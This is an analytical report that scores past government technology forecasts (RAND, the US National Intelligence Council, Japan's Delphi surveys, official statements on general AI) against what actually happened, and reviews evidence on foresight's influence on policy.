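The National Intelligence Council's *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) relied much more on consultation. The project took about a year and involved more than a thousand people, according to KurzweilAI's *National Intelligence Council Releases 2020 Project Report* (2005). The council held six seminars on five continents and wrote scenarios as fictional documents, including the diary of a UN secretary-general in September 2020. RAND's research was meant to inform this outlook but continued until August 2005, eight months after the outlook came out.

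SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a Californian consultancy, prepared the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008). Its analysts used online discussion, a workshop and several rounds of screening to narrow 102 candidate technologies to the six that seemed most likely to strengthen or weaken US power by 2025. For each, they wrote four scenarios, usually based on different combinations of technical progress and political support.

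The National Intelligence Council used that study in *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008. Hundreds of people contributed to the report, and the council shared drafts with them online and in meetings in several countries.

### RAND's sixteen applications

In the table, an application came about if, by the end of 2020, people ordinarily used it in the form RAND defined and about as widely as RAND expected. "Partly" means the application met only part of the definition or spread much less widely than expected. A "disputed" market is one where RAND expected serious policy objections.

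| Application | Ready by 2020? | Market | Spread | Verdict | Evidence at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power cheap enough for poor areas | Likely | Medium | Limited | Came about | Hundreds of millions of people used solar lamps or home systems |
| Rural phones and internet without wires | Highly likely | Large | Global | Came about | Mobile broadband networks covered over 90% of the world's people |
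| Devices for information anywhere, anytime | Highly likely | Medium | Limited | Came about | Billions of people had smartphones |
| Genetically modified crops | Highly likely | Disputed | Limited | Partly | Pest-resistant crops were common, staples with added vitamins were not |
| Rapid biological tests | Highly likely | Large | Global | Came about | Hospital machines checked a sample for about twenty germs in about an hour |
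| Filters and catalysts for clean water | Likely | Medium | Limited | Partly | Millions of Asian homes had purifiers, but many places with unsafe water had nothing as reliable |
| Drugs that target tumours and germs | Highly likely | Medium | Limited | Partly | Antibodies carried drugs into several cancers but still harmed healthy tissue |
| Cheap self-sufficient housing | Unlikely | Large | Global | Did not come about | No such housing was widely available |
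| Green manufacturing | Likely | Medium | Limited | Too vague | Many factories cut toxic waste, but RAND set no amount |
| Radio tags on products and people | Highly likely | Medium | Global | Partly | Clothing shops tagged billions of items, while most groceries had only barcodes |
| Hybrid cars | Highly likely | Large | Global | Came about | Toyota alone had sold over 15 million |
| Networked sensors in most public places | Highly likely | Disputed | Global | Partly | Cameras covered many Chinese cities, but not most public places elsewhere |
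| Engineered living tissue | Likely | Medium | Limited | Partly | Surgeons used engineered skin and cartilage, but not livers |
| Better diagnosis and surgery | Likely | Large | Global | Too vague | Methods improved, but RAND gave no measure |
| Wearable computers | Uncertain | Medium | Limited | Came about | Smartwatches were ordinary consumer goods |
| Quantum cryptography | Likely | Large | Global | Partly | China had a 2,000-kilometre link, but few banks anywhere used the method |

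Of RAND's forecasts, 38% came true in full and 81% came true at least partly. With half credit for those that came true only partly, RAND's score is 59%, compared with 40% for the 2002 report on converging technologies. RAND's forecasts covered a shorter period, and most described a single product or method rather than a broad social change.

The first figure, the share of full successes, depends heavily on who is judging. RAND defined the crops, the water filters and the targeted drugs as capabilities, so a lenient judge could say that the capability existed by 2020, however few people benefited. That would raise the share to 56%. A strict judge could object that a solar lamp doesn't pump water and that hardly anyone wore clothes with built-in computers, which would lower the share to 25%.

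Several of the applications were also safe choices. By the time RAND published, drivers had bought more than a million hybrids, Wal-Mart was tracking pallets with radio tags, and two companies had built quantum encoding devices. Anyone who assumed that new products would keep spreading would have made many of the same predictions.

### Whether the ratings helped

The applications that RAND rated more feasible did somewhat better. Of the eight it called highly likely, four came about and four partly did, for a score of 75% when partial successes count as half. The six it called likely scored 42%, or 63% without the two vague ones. The one it called unlikely failed. Wearable computers were an exception to this pattern because they succeeded even though RAND was unsure about them.

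Sixteen cases can't establish much, and the ranking had already removed most of the applications with low ratings, so the full list of 56 is a better test. RAND rated twelve of them unlikely or highly unlikely to be ready by 2020, including hydrogen cars, quantum computers, brain chips and memory-enhancing drugs. Judged by name alone, only two of the twelve were in ordinary use by then: books printed to order, and drugs designed for patients with particular genes. The low ratings were therefore a good guide to what to ignore, like the NBIC contributors' late dates.

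The market ratings did not help predict which applications would score well. With half credit, applications with a large expected market scored 58%, and those with a medium one scored 63%.

RAND was least accurate about where technologies would spread. It expected devices for accessing information anywhere to sell mainly in rich countries, but by 2020 China and India had the most smartphone users. It also expected solar power to struggle where a working electricity grid already existed, but most of the world's solar panels now feed such grids. The verdict of "came about" for solar is correct for the application RAND defined, but that application is only a small part of how solar power is used.

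The clearest mistake concerned China. RAND wrote that information devices, pervasive sensors, tissue engineering and wearable computers were unlikely to spread widely outside "the most scientifically advanced countries", a group that did not include China. By 2020 China was the largest smartphone market and had the most surveillance cameras of any country.

The method made this error likely. The team rated 29 countries by how many of the sixteen applications each could acquire, and by how many of ten drivers and ten barriers it had, such as infrastructure, education and governance. It based these ratings mostly on statistics of the time, and China's economy more than tripled over the next fifteen years. The team correctly expected China and India to narrow the gap, but it did not estimate how far fifteen years of growth might take them.

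### The six disruptive technologies

The National Intelligence Council called a technology disruptive if it could noticeably raise or lower US geopolitical, military or economic power, or social cohesion. The table uses that standard. Many of the dates come from scenarios, so the verdicts apply only to the choice of technologies.

| Technology | Dates in the study | Verdict | Evidence by the end of 2025 |
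|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing human ageing | Treatments by 2025 in the best scenario | Did not come about | No trial had shown that a treatment slows ageing in people |
| Energy storage | A hydrogen economy by 2025 in one scenario | Partly | About a quarter of new cars had a plug, but hydrogen remained marginal |
| Biofuels and bio-based chemicals | Refineries for plant waste common by 2020, or biofuels at only 5% of US transport fuel in 2025 | Did not come about | Biofuels supplied roughly 6%, mostly from food crops |
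| Clean coal | Cheap carbon capture by 2020, or coal in decline | Did not come about | Only a handful of coal plants captured their carbon |
| Service robots | A $15 billion market by 2015, useful home robots by 2020, far more autonomous military systems by 2025 | Partly | Drones changed warfare, while most home robots only cleaned floors |
| Internet of things | Walk-through checkouts normal by 2017, or everyday objects online only by about 2035 | Partly | Many homes had connected speakers and doorbells, but food packages were not online |

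The verdict on clean coal needs a caveat, because almost any outcome could justify the study's choice of it. The study counted clean coal as disruptive if it succeeded and also if it failed after people had come to rely on it.

The scenarios were often so far apart that the outcome was bound to fall between them. In one, coal supplied nearly two thirds of US electricity by 2025, and wind and solar no more than 10%. In another, carbon rules drove coal into decline. Coal's share of US electricity did fall, from about half in 2007 to about a sixth, but cheap natural gas was a bigger cause than carbon rules. An official who had prepared for the second scenario would have been ready for coal's decline, but might have been watching carbon rules rather than gas prices.

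Some of the study's plain statements about robots were accurate. It forecast that their greatest effect would be military, and it warned that terrorists might use unmanned systems as simple robots became easier to buy. By 2017, Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial drones. The study also warned correctly that connected objects would spread security risks. In 2016, hackers took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices and used them to knock major websites offline. The study's market figure for robots was too high, since sales in 2015 were about half of the $15 billion it gave as possible.

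In one scenario, iRobot, the American maker of robot vacuum cleaners, sells its household business in 2015 because of Chinese competition. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. A fair scorer who counted this as a hit that came ten years late would also have to count the same study's scenario in which the American robot industry thrives.

The study was weakest on energy. It treated oil at $100 a barrel as a sign of a possible future crisis, although US crude had already averaged more than that in March 2008, the month before publication. It was right to choose energy storage, which changed the car industry within fifteen years. But none of its four scenarios had ordinary lithium batteries becoming cheap enough to compete with petrol, as they later did. In two, batteries improved only slightly or played a supporting part in a fossil-fuel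 economy, in a third nothing important improved, and in the last hydrogen took over.

### What the documents missed

Omitting a development counts against a report only if a careful reader of the evidence at the time could have foreseen it. The following cases differ greatly in how foreseeable they were.

RAND expected cheap solar power to come from new organic materials and from polymers that imitate biological processes. It came from ordinary silicon panels, whose price fell by more than 90% between 2005 and 2020. Much of that fall was predictable. Since the 1970s, panel prices had dropped by about 20% each time the total amount ever produced doubled. If installed capacity had kept growing by 30% a year, as it had in the early 2000s, it would have doubled almost six times in fifteen years, and the price would have fallen to about 28% of its starting level. In 2006 a silicon shortage was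 pushing prices up, which may explain why few people trusted the longer trend.

The National Intelligence Council's 2025 outlook was further off in judging that new energy technologies "probably will not be commercially viable and widespread by 2025". It cited a study finding that a new way of producing energy takes 25 years on average to become widely adopted. Wind and solar supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2025, and *The next energy era* (2025), by the consultancy Rystad Energy, describes renewables as expanding faster than any earlier energy technology. The council was right that renewables would not replace fossil fuels by then. It was also more accurate in its hedge than in its forecast, since it said that solar, wind and better batteries offered the best chance of a quick transition if one did happen.

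RAND thought plug-in hybrids might fill the gap until hydrogen cars arrived, and its list has no ordinary car that runs on batteries alone. The price of lithium battery packs fell by almost 90% between 2010 and 2020. The price of the small cells in laptops had been falling since the early 1990s. Tesla showed its first electric sports car in 2006, too late for RAND to consider in its research but two years before the 2008 study.

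**Shale oil and gas.** The council's 2025 outlook warned that oil and gas production would become concentrated in unstable regions. Instead, the United States became the world's largest crude oil producer in 2018, because companies had learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. This was probably the most avoidable miss. Gas production from Texan shale had been growing for years. The council held its conference on disruptive technologies on 10 April 2008, according to the project page of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, and the US Geological Survey announced the same day that a shale formation in North Dakota and Montana held 25 times as much recoverable oil as it had estimated in 1995.

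RAND came close to predicting smartphones, since it described portable devices that combined voice, text, pictures and video. It did not foresee that the phone would become a platform for other companies' software, but there was little sign of that in 2005. There were more signs by April 2008, when the iPhone had been on sale for ten months and Apple had announced that outsiders could write programs for it. The 2008 study's scenarios include phones that read tags on food packages, but in them the phone is an accessory to the internet of things.

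Neither RAND's 56 applications nor the council's six technologies include social networks. RAND's omission is understandable, since Facebook was a service for students when RAND did its research. By August 2008 Facebook had over 100 million users. The council did better in its 2004 scenarios, one of which described a religious movement that won followers around the world online. Its staff evidently saw that the internet could organise people, but in 2008 they looked for disruption mainly in machines and fuels.

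**Gene editing.** RAND's rating of "uncertain" for gene therapy was sensible. Researchers had corrected a mutation in human cells with engineered proteins by 2005, so a specialist could have forecast that editing would improve. But nobody could reasonably have forecast CRISPR, which came from research on how bacteria fight viruses and made editing cheap and easy after 2012.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was a decades-old idea when a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues revived interest in it. But the results that convinced most researchers came only in 2012, after large collections of labelled images and fast graphics chips became available. The 2008 study named artificial intelligence as the main obstacle to useful robots, which was a reasonable view at the time.

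Shale, solar panels and batteries were all existing technologies that were getting cheaper or spreading quickly, but the outlooks gave more attention to newer alternatives such as hydrogen and organic solar cells. Checking existing products for steep cost or production trends would have found shale, solar panels and batteries, but not CRISPR.

### Looking back at Global Trends

The fullest outside review of the 2004 outlook is Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020). It lists six things the council got right, three it got partly right and four it got wrong. The successes include the council's forecasts of growing rivalry between the United States and China and of weaker American alliances. The failures include its judgement that Russia was unlikely to regain control over former Soviet states, and its tendency to treat globalisation as irreversible.

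Almost everything on the list is about geopolitics. The only dated technology forecast is that North Korea would have nuclear-capable missiles able to reach the United States "well before 2020". North Korea first tested a missile with roughly that range in July 2017, so the forecast was right, but only barely if "well before" means more than a couple of years.

Defense One's review also treats scenarios as forecasts, which inflates its counts of both hits and misses. The review credits the council for the "America Firster" groups in the secretary-general's fictional diary and faults it for a scenario about a clash over Taiwan.

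The National Intelligence Council has also reviewed some of its own forecasts. Its 2025 outlook included a comparison with the 2020 outlook and a section on long-range projections titled "A Cautionary Tale". In *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the council's staff recalled that earlier editions had forecast new diseases and imagined a pandemic, but admitted that they had not fully understood how disruptive one could be. The admission is useful because the council could easily have counted the pandemic as a successful forecast.

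The council usually answers critics by saying that its outlooks are meant to broaden thinking rather than to predict accurately. An introduction to the 2025 outlook, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), describes it as a way of opening minds to developments that readers might otherwise miss, not "an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing." The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2008) said the series was meant to prompt public discussion. Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* describes the later edition as a framework for policymakers that doesn't aim to predict.

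Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, gave a better argument in his foreword to the 2025 outlook. He wrote that leaders who dislike where events are heading can act to change them, which is similar to Cuhls's argument about Japan's surveys. This could apply to some of the political forecasts, but it doesn't explain the misses in technology, such as the fall in solar panel prices, which wasn't a reaction to the council's forecast.

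The defence works for the scenarios but much less well for the rest. If the purpose is to draw attention to what readers might miss, omissions matter more than wrong dates, and readers needed help to notice shale, batteries and social media. Officials also have limited time, and any time they spent on clean coal and hydrogen left less for these developments.

Both outlooks also contain judgements about what will or probably won't happen, which readers will almost inevitably take as forecasts. Probabilities would have made these judgements more useful without making the documents less thought-provoking. "Probably will not" could mean that new energy technologies had a 45% or a 5% chance of becoming widespread by 2025, and an official deciding whether to plan for cheap solar power needed to know which.

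## What official foresight said about artificial intelligence

A US intelligence study in 2008 called artificial intelligence the main obstacle to useful robots, but no topic in Japan's 2010 expert survey named it. After 2010, official bodies that forecast dates for AI's progress mostly expected software that writes, talks and programs to arrive several years later than it did, though their dates for some machines that have to work in the physical world were too early.

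### Topics that came and went with the booms

Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched all twelve of Japan's surveys for topics containing "AI" or its Japanese equivalent and found 122, none in the first three surveys.

| Survey | Topics naming AI | All topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (1987) | 13 | 1,071 | 1.2% |
| Fifth (1992) | 14 | 1,149 | 1.2% |
| Sixth (1997) | 10 | 1,072 | 0.9% |
| Seventh (2001) | 5 | 1,065 | 0.5% |
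| Eighth (2005) | 1 | 858 | 0.1% |
| Ninth (2010) | 0 | 832 | 0% |
| Tenth (2015) | 6 | 932 | 0.6% |
| Eleventh (2019) | 29 | 702 | 4.1% |
| Twelfth (2025) | 44 | 836 | 5.3% |

Only one AI topic was left in 2005, a chip that could understand emotions, and respondents rated it less important each time it appeared. Attention to AI was therefore lowest just before 2012, when deep learning began to convince most researchers.

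Kishimoto and Tomizawa think the choice of topics follows waves of enthusiasm. Committees choose topics a few years before a survey comes out, so the 1987 list dates from the early 1980s, when the second AI boom was starting. The rise from 2015 likewise follows the third boom, which Kishimoto and Tomizawa date from 2010. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's research centre, CRDS, describes the same cycle in *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* (2025), where booms and disillusionment have alternated since the late 1950s.

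The explanation fits, although two booms are too few to test it well. Following a boom isn't always a mistake, because by 2015 neural networks had produced real results that a committee should have noticed. The lists of 2005 and 2010 are harder to defend because they were meant to cover the next thirty years, and a field's poor reputation in one decade is weak evidence about its progress over the next three.

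A keyword count also partly reflects which terms are in fashion. Many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when it was out of favour and wrote about machine learning or speech recognition instead. The count also leaves out the two 2019 topics closest to today's chatbots, on natural conversation and on generating text and images, because neither contains the term. So the zero in 2010 doesn't prove that the committees ignored everything we would now call AI.

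The topics themselves also changed. Lists from the second boom included computer chips joined to living cells, which appeared in four consecutive surveys and never came close to being achieved. Later lists have more practical topics, such as diagnosis and drug development. One idea appeared in both periods. The 1987 and 1992 lists included a workstation that stands in for a secretary, and the 2019 list included AI that does a secretary's work.

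### The 2019 forecasts against late 2026

The 2019 survey is the best official test of AI timing because it gives two dates for each topic, and some of those dates have passed. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019) defines "technical" realization as the point when a technology performs as intended somewhere in the world, even if only in a laboratory. It defines "social" realization as the point when people in Japan can use the technology as a product or service or, in some cases, when it has spread. The assessments in the last column are this reference's own.

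| Topic | Technical | Social | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | In ordinary use since 2022–23 |
| Conversation that feels natural | 2028 | 2030 | In ordinary use since about 2023 |
| Extracting wanted information from free text and conversation | 2026 | 2029 | In ordinary use since about 2023 |
| AI that does a secretary's work, from meetings to budgets | 2027 | 2030 | Partly: agents draft and schedule, people still control spending |
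| Software that writes, debugs and tests programs | 2029 | 2032 | Largely here: agents build and test large programs |
| A theory of why deep learning works | 2028 | 2030 | No accepted theory |
| Factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries without staff | 2026 | 2029 | Examples exist, but most still need people |
| Widespread farming without people, using self-driving tractors | 2026 | 2027 | Tractors are on sale, few farms run without people |
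| About 30% of working-age people not working, because of AI | 2032 | 2036 | Nowhere near |

The three language forecasts at the top set the technical date about three to five years too late and the social date six or seven years too late. All three social dates are misses under Mullins's 30% window, which runs from 2026 to 2032 for text generation. Japan's own auditors ignore the forecast year, so they will almost certainly record all three topics as successes.

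The programming topic should be rated "partly realized" for now. It also predicts that programmers will be able to find and download the world's open-source modules in one place, which has little to do with AI. Because of that clause, a strict judge could keep the rating at "partly realized" for years after the more important part, about AI, has come true.

The respondents had some warning. OpenAI published samples of fluent text from its GPT-2 model on 14 February 2019, six days before the first questionnaire opened. But GPT-2's text became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and few people were confident enough to predict that much larger versions would fix this.

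The dates also vary little from topic to topic. Of the 107 topics in computing and services, 84 had a technical date between 2026 and 2030. Respondents seem to have shared a feeling that most things take about ten years, rather than estimating each topic separately. The answer form may have encouraged this, since respondents chose from five-year bands and the first future band was "2025 or earlier". Someone who expected good text generation in 2021 had to tick the same box as someone who expected it in 2025. But the form can't explain the whole error, because more than half of the respondents did not tick that box.

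Respondents also misjudged how long technologies would take to move from the laboratory to public use. They usually allowed two or three years between the technical and social dates. For chatbots there was almost no gap, because anyone with a browser could use one on the day it was released. Farms and warehouses can't adopt AI as easily, and the forecasts for them now look too early.

The survey's importance ratings would not have helped readers pick out the coming technology. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents gave text and image generation 0.74, the third-lowest score of the eleven topics on data science and AI. Robots that inspect buildings got 1.50. Most respondents in this field were academics (69%) and only 22% were from companies, but companies built the models that proved the respondents' forecasts wrong. Only NISTEP could check whether the company staff gave earlier dates.

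NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) includes a topic describing a society in which AI can automate most work and, as a result, about 30% of the working generation does not work. AI could become able to automate most work without this result, because people may do other jobs or governments may slow the change.

### Expert-level AI on the 2025 list

By the next survey, AI was part of a field's name. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) set the horizon at 2055 and scheduled the questionnaires for June to September 2024, so the "2025" forecasts record opinion from that summer.

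The list includes general-purpose AI at or above the level of specialists, AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment or proof, and measures to deal with a "singularity" in which AI overtakes people. Committees chose these as developments for the next thirty years. Two years later, some are arguably already partly realized. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and other software has checked the proofs line by line. AI systems also propose hypotheses and experiments in laboratory science, but people or specialized robots still do most of the physical work.

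Expert-level general AI is harder to judge. The best models match or beat specialists on many written tasks and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, but they also make visual mistakes a child would not. The topic is arguably nearly realized if "general" means most intellectual work, but it could be years away if the term also covers reliability and physical work.

Respondents did not treat advanced AI as urgent. Kishimoto and Tomizawa report importance scores of 79 out of 100 for expert-level general AI and 72 for hypothesis-testing AI. The survey's five highest-rated topics, listed by the science journalist 小岩井 (2026), concern battery recycling, urban floods, failing river embankments, computer intrusions and weather forecasting. They score between 95 and 99 when converted to the same scale. The gap may partly reflect who was answering, since different specialists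 rated each field, and Japan's rivers give it good reason to worry about floods. Still, an official who ranked research by these scores would have put expert-level AI well down the list.

AI featured more prominently in answers to open questions. In three surveys, NISTEP asked its network of experts which technologies they were watching (黒木, 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*). The more than 2,300 answers mentioned AI especially often, and many came from people outside computer science. But NISTEP collected them between 2020 and 2023, when the AI boom was already obvious, so they don't show that an open question would have identified deep learning in 2010.

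### Two verdicts that depend on the judge or the date

The 1992 respondents expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. At the end of 2009, Japan's panels judged this partly realized, and Yokoo lists it among the topics that came more than five years early. It is unclear what the panels had in mind, since speech recognition still made constant errors and few researchers were working on neural networks. Their judgment also seems inconsistent with the 2010 survey, which they were preparing at the time and which had no topic that named AI.

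A judge in 2026 could defend three other verdicts. If mimicking thought means producing the results of thought, language models arguably managed it between 2022 and 2024, five to seven years late but inside Mullins's window for a 25-year forecast. If it means working the way a brain does, the forecast failed, because these models resemble brains only loosely and nobody knows exactly how brains produce thoughts. The third and best verdict is that the topic is too vague to score, because no evidence could settle which reading is right.

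The verdict on the other case depends on when it is assessed. In 1977, respondents expected programming by voice to be practical by 1996, as a way of making computers easier to use. The panels later judged it unrealized because of low need. That was reasonable in 2010, since hardly anyone wanted to dictate code with all its brackets and semicolons. By 2026, programmers could describe a program in ordinary speech and have an agent write it. Most still type, but the technology is usable, so the forecast came true about thirty years late.

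The panels attributed the failure to a lack of demand for voice programming, which was largely the result of an unsolved technical problem. People did not need voice programming while computers required exact code, but they found a use for it once computers could interpret instructions in ordinary language. Other "low need" verdicts in the Japanese record may have the same explanation.

In a third old topic, the 1992 respondents were too optimistic about software. They expected better verification to make large programs quick to develop and free of errors by 2009. The panels judged that this had not happened, for technical reasons. Large programs can now be developed quickly, but they still contain errors.

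### What governments said about general AI

Outside Japan, officials rarely gave dates for general AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The clearest early statement is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It considered human-level general AI very unlikely within twenty years, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent systems should have little effect on current policy.

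| Statement | Made | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US science council: no general AI for "at least decades" | 2016 | Not due until 2036 |
| UK budget: fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | 2017 | Did not come about |
| EU planning assumption: AI approaches human reasoning around 2050 | About 2020 | Far too late |
| House of Lords committee: AI almost certainly poses no existential threat within three years | 2024 | Not due until February 2027 |
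| European Commission president: AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | 2025 | Came about |

The American statement has survived its first ten years on a strict definition of general AI, since today's models still fall short of people on some visual tasks and on long, open-ended work. But the committee had wanted the forecast to justify leaving the subject alone, and it has served that purpose badly. Within seven years of the statement, governments were discussing how to control far more capable systems. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. The Commission gave no arrival date, but it presumably would not have recommended a crash programme if it thought general AI was fifty years away.

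Both European statements come from a May 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She recalled that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and said she now expected it to do so in 2026. "Approach" is a loose word, but by late 2026 models were solving research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which satisfies all but a very demanding reading. Her date turned out about right, but critics were right to object that she had relied on predictions by the heads of AI companies, who profit from excitement about AI.

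British government bodies mostly avoided dated predictions about AI. The *National AI Strategy* (2021) promised to take the long-term risk of general AI seriously, a promise that no event could prove wrong. In 2023 GO-Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which a system becomes too capable to test properly. These can't be scored for accuracy because they describe possible futures without predicting which will happen.

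The House of Lords committee did better in its inquiry into large language models. It judged existential harm almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. Readers will be able to check these forecasts because they cover set periods and use standard terms that correspond to rough probabilities. If the three-year forecast is correct in 2027, however, that won't prove much, because nearly everyone would have given the same answer for so short a period.

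The main official AI forecast that proved too early was for driverless cars. In its 2017 budget, the British government said it aimed to have fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on the roads by 2021. This was partly a target rather than a forecast, and Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 2024. The technology wasn't ready either, and the government later scheduled the first pilots of commercial driverless services for 2026.

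International experts were as cautious as the British. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described their disagreement about how fast capabilities would grow and did not endorse a date for the arrival of general AI. That was honest, but officials had to choose their own assumption about the pace of progress.

### Researchers and forecasters made the same mistake

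Governments could hardly have got better dates by asking AI researchers, whose forecasts were wrong in the same direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on AI benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records in earlier contests.

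| Question | Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Researchers, 2016 | About 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a good high-school essay | Researchers, 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Researchers, 2016 | About 2066 | By 2026 |
| Fold laundry as fast as shop staff | Researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | Not achieved by then |
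| Score on competition mathematics, June 2022 | Paid forecasters, 2021 | 13% | 50% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2% chance | July 2025 |
| The same | AI experts, 2022 | 9% chance | July 2025 |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The AI experts' median forecast for this result had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035.

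One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The institute's results across four questions about AI benchmarks are stronger evidence of poor calibration, because the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the AI experts about 25%. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they probably reflect one large mistake rather than four.

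The experts still did better than the superforecasters. Superforecasters usually do well because they remember that most dramatic things don't happen. This habit makes them less accurate when a field is changing quickly. The experts knew more about the latest models, but their estimate of 9% was also much too low.

The 2016 committee explicitly adopted outside experts' view, so its statement was not independent evidence. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task then moved from about 2060 in Grace's 2022 survey to 2047 in the one a year later. A change that large in one year suggests that neither date had a strong basis. An official who had used the 2022 figure for a long-term plan would have needed to rewrite the plan almost at once.

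The bias may have shrunk since then. Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI benchmark scores and the revenue of leading AI companies. On average, their benchmark predictions were fairly close, but they greatly underestimated revenue. These were one-year forecasts by people who followed AI closely, so they are weak evidence of how well a ministry would forecast over twenty years.

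### Does AI contradict the finding that foresight is too optimistic?

Official technology forecasts have mostly been too early, as in Britain's Delphi survey. AI seems to be an exception, but only for some periods and some tasks. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer's RAND panel expected a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by about 1990. Japan's respondents expected voice programming by 1996 and error-free software by 2009. These forecasts were too optimistic, like most for other technologies. Most of the forecasts that put AI advances too late were made from 2016 to 2022, just before language models improved sharply.

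Even in those years, the errors depended on the kind of task. The dates forecast for text, code and mathematics were too late, while those for laundry and driverless cars were too early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the people who underestimated AI also overestimated progress in climate technology, including cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They seem to have expected moderate progress everywhere, but AI sped up and climate technology depended on building expensive plants.

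Judging foresight by its AI forecasts also introduces selection bias. People examine these forecasts because AI has succeeded, and forecasts for a technology chosen after a breakthrough tend to look too cautious. Forecasts for nuclear fusion or room-temperature superconductors, by contrast, would look too optimistic. A fairer test would be to score in 2030 all 107 computing topics from the 2019 survey, including those on payments and quantum networks. The farming, warehouse and deep-learning-theory topics already show that some predicted dates will be too early.

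The general finding still holds for technology as a whole, but it is a poor guide for correcting AI forecasts. An official who added ten years to every date, based on the Delphi record, would have moved the forecast for natural conversation from 2030 to 2040, making a bad forecast much worse.

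## What foresight did for policy, whatever its accuracy

Many people who run foresight programmes think it is a mistake to judge them by whether their forecasts came true. They say foresight is meant to prepare governments for change and get people working towards shared goals, and a forecast that misses its date can still do both. Evaluations of national programmes partly support this view, because several exercises brought new people together and a few shaped official plans or budgets. But much of the evidence is participants' own opinion, and the main reviews found no evaluation proving that foresight led to better results.

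### Why accuracy might be the wrong test

Havas (2005), in *Terminology and Methodology for Benchmarking Foresight Programmes*, argues that most technological and business trends, unlike population trends, can change radically within 10 to 15 years, so extending them is of limited use. In his view, a government can instead consider several futures and help the main players agree on one worth pursuing. Companies, ministries and researchers can then plan around each other's intentions, which makes the future less uncertain for all of them. This works only if the participants have enough power to influence the outcome.

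Forecasts can also change what happens. When people heed a warning, they can prevent what it predicts. *What we got wrong*, an article from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, gives the examples of the millennium computer bug, the ozone layer, acid rain and HIV/AIDS. Other forecasts may come true because they attract money and effort to a goal. Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, write that participants shape the future by aligning their expectations, which creates a "self-fulfilling prophecy". According to Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, the Japanese forecaster Satoru Kondo thought the Delphi surveys mattered because they gave research a direction, not because their forecasts were correct.

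If this is right, a hit rate counts a warning as a miss when it succeeds in preventing the predicted outcome, and is a poor measure of whether an exercise was worth holding. The National Research Council considers accuracy desirable but not essential, and would judge a forecast by whether decisions turned out better than they would have without it.

Evaluators have largely moved away from accuracy too. *Impact of technology foresight* (Harper, 2013), an evidence review for the British innovation foundation Nesta, divides foresight into five "generations". Accuracy is a criterion only for the first, which tried to pick winning technologies. Evaluators judge the later ones by criteria such as whether they created new networks and whether anyone adopted their priorities. The sponsors' choice of these criteria doesn't show that they were right to stop measuring accuracy.

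### What the European evaluations found

Havas and colleagues had only four evaluations to work with. A fifth, of Germany's Futur programme, was not public.

| Programme | Evaluated | Clearest effect on policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | 2004 | Later policy documents reused its text | Little influence on the direction of research |
| Malta, 2002–04 | 2005 | A new research strategy and funding programme | Harper, of Malta's science council, co-wrote the analysis |
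| Sweden, 2002–04 | 2005 | Little direct effect on decisions | The main report came too late for the research bill |
| UK, from 2002 | 2006 | Helped to protect the flood-defence budget | Effects varied greatly between projects |

The evaluators reported while each programme was still running or within three years of its end, so they could see whether officials had used the results but not whether the resulting policies worked.

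The British flood project had the clearest link to government funding. The Treasury said it made an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set in 2002, the year the programme began. The project therefore helped to defend an existing level of funding. A project on uses of the electromagnetic spectrum also influenced public funding calls, but researchers and companies responded less than expected.

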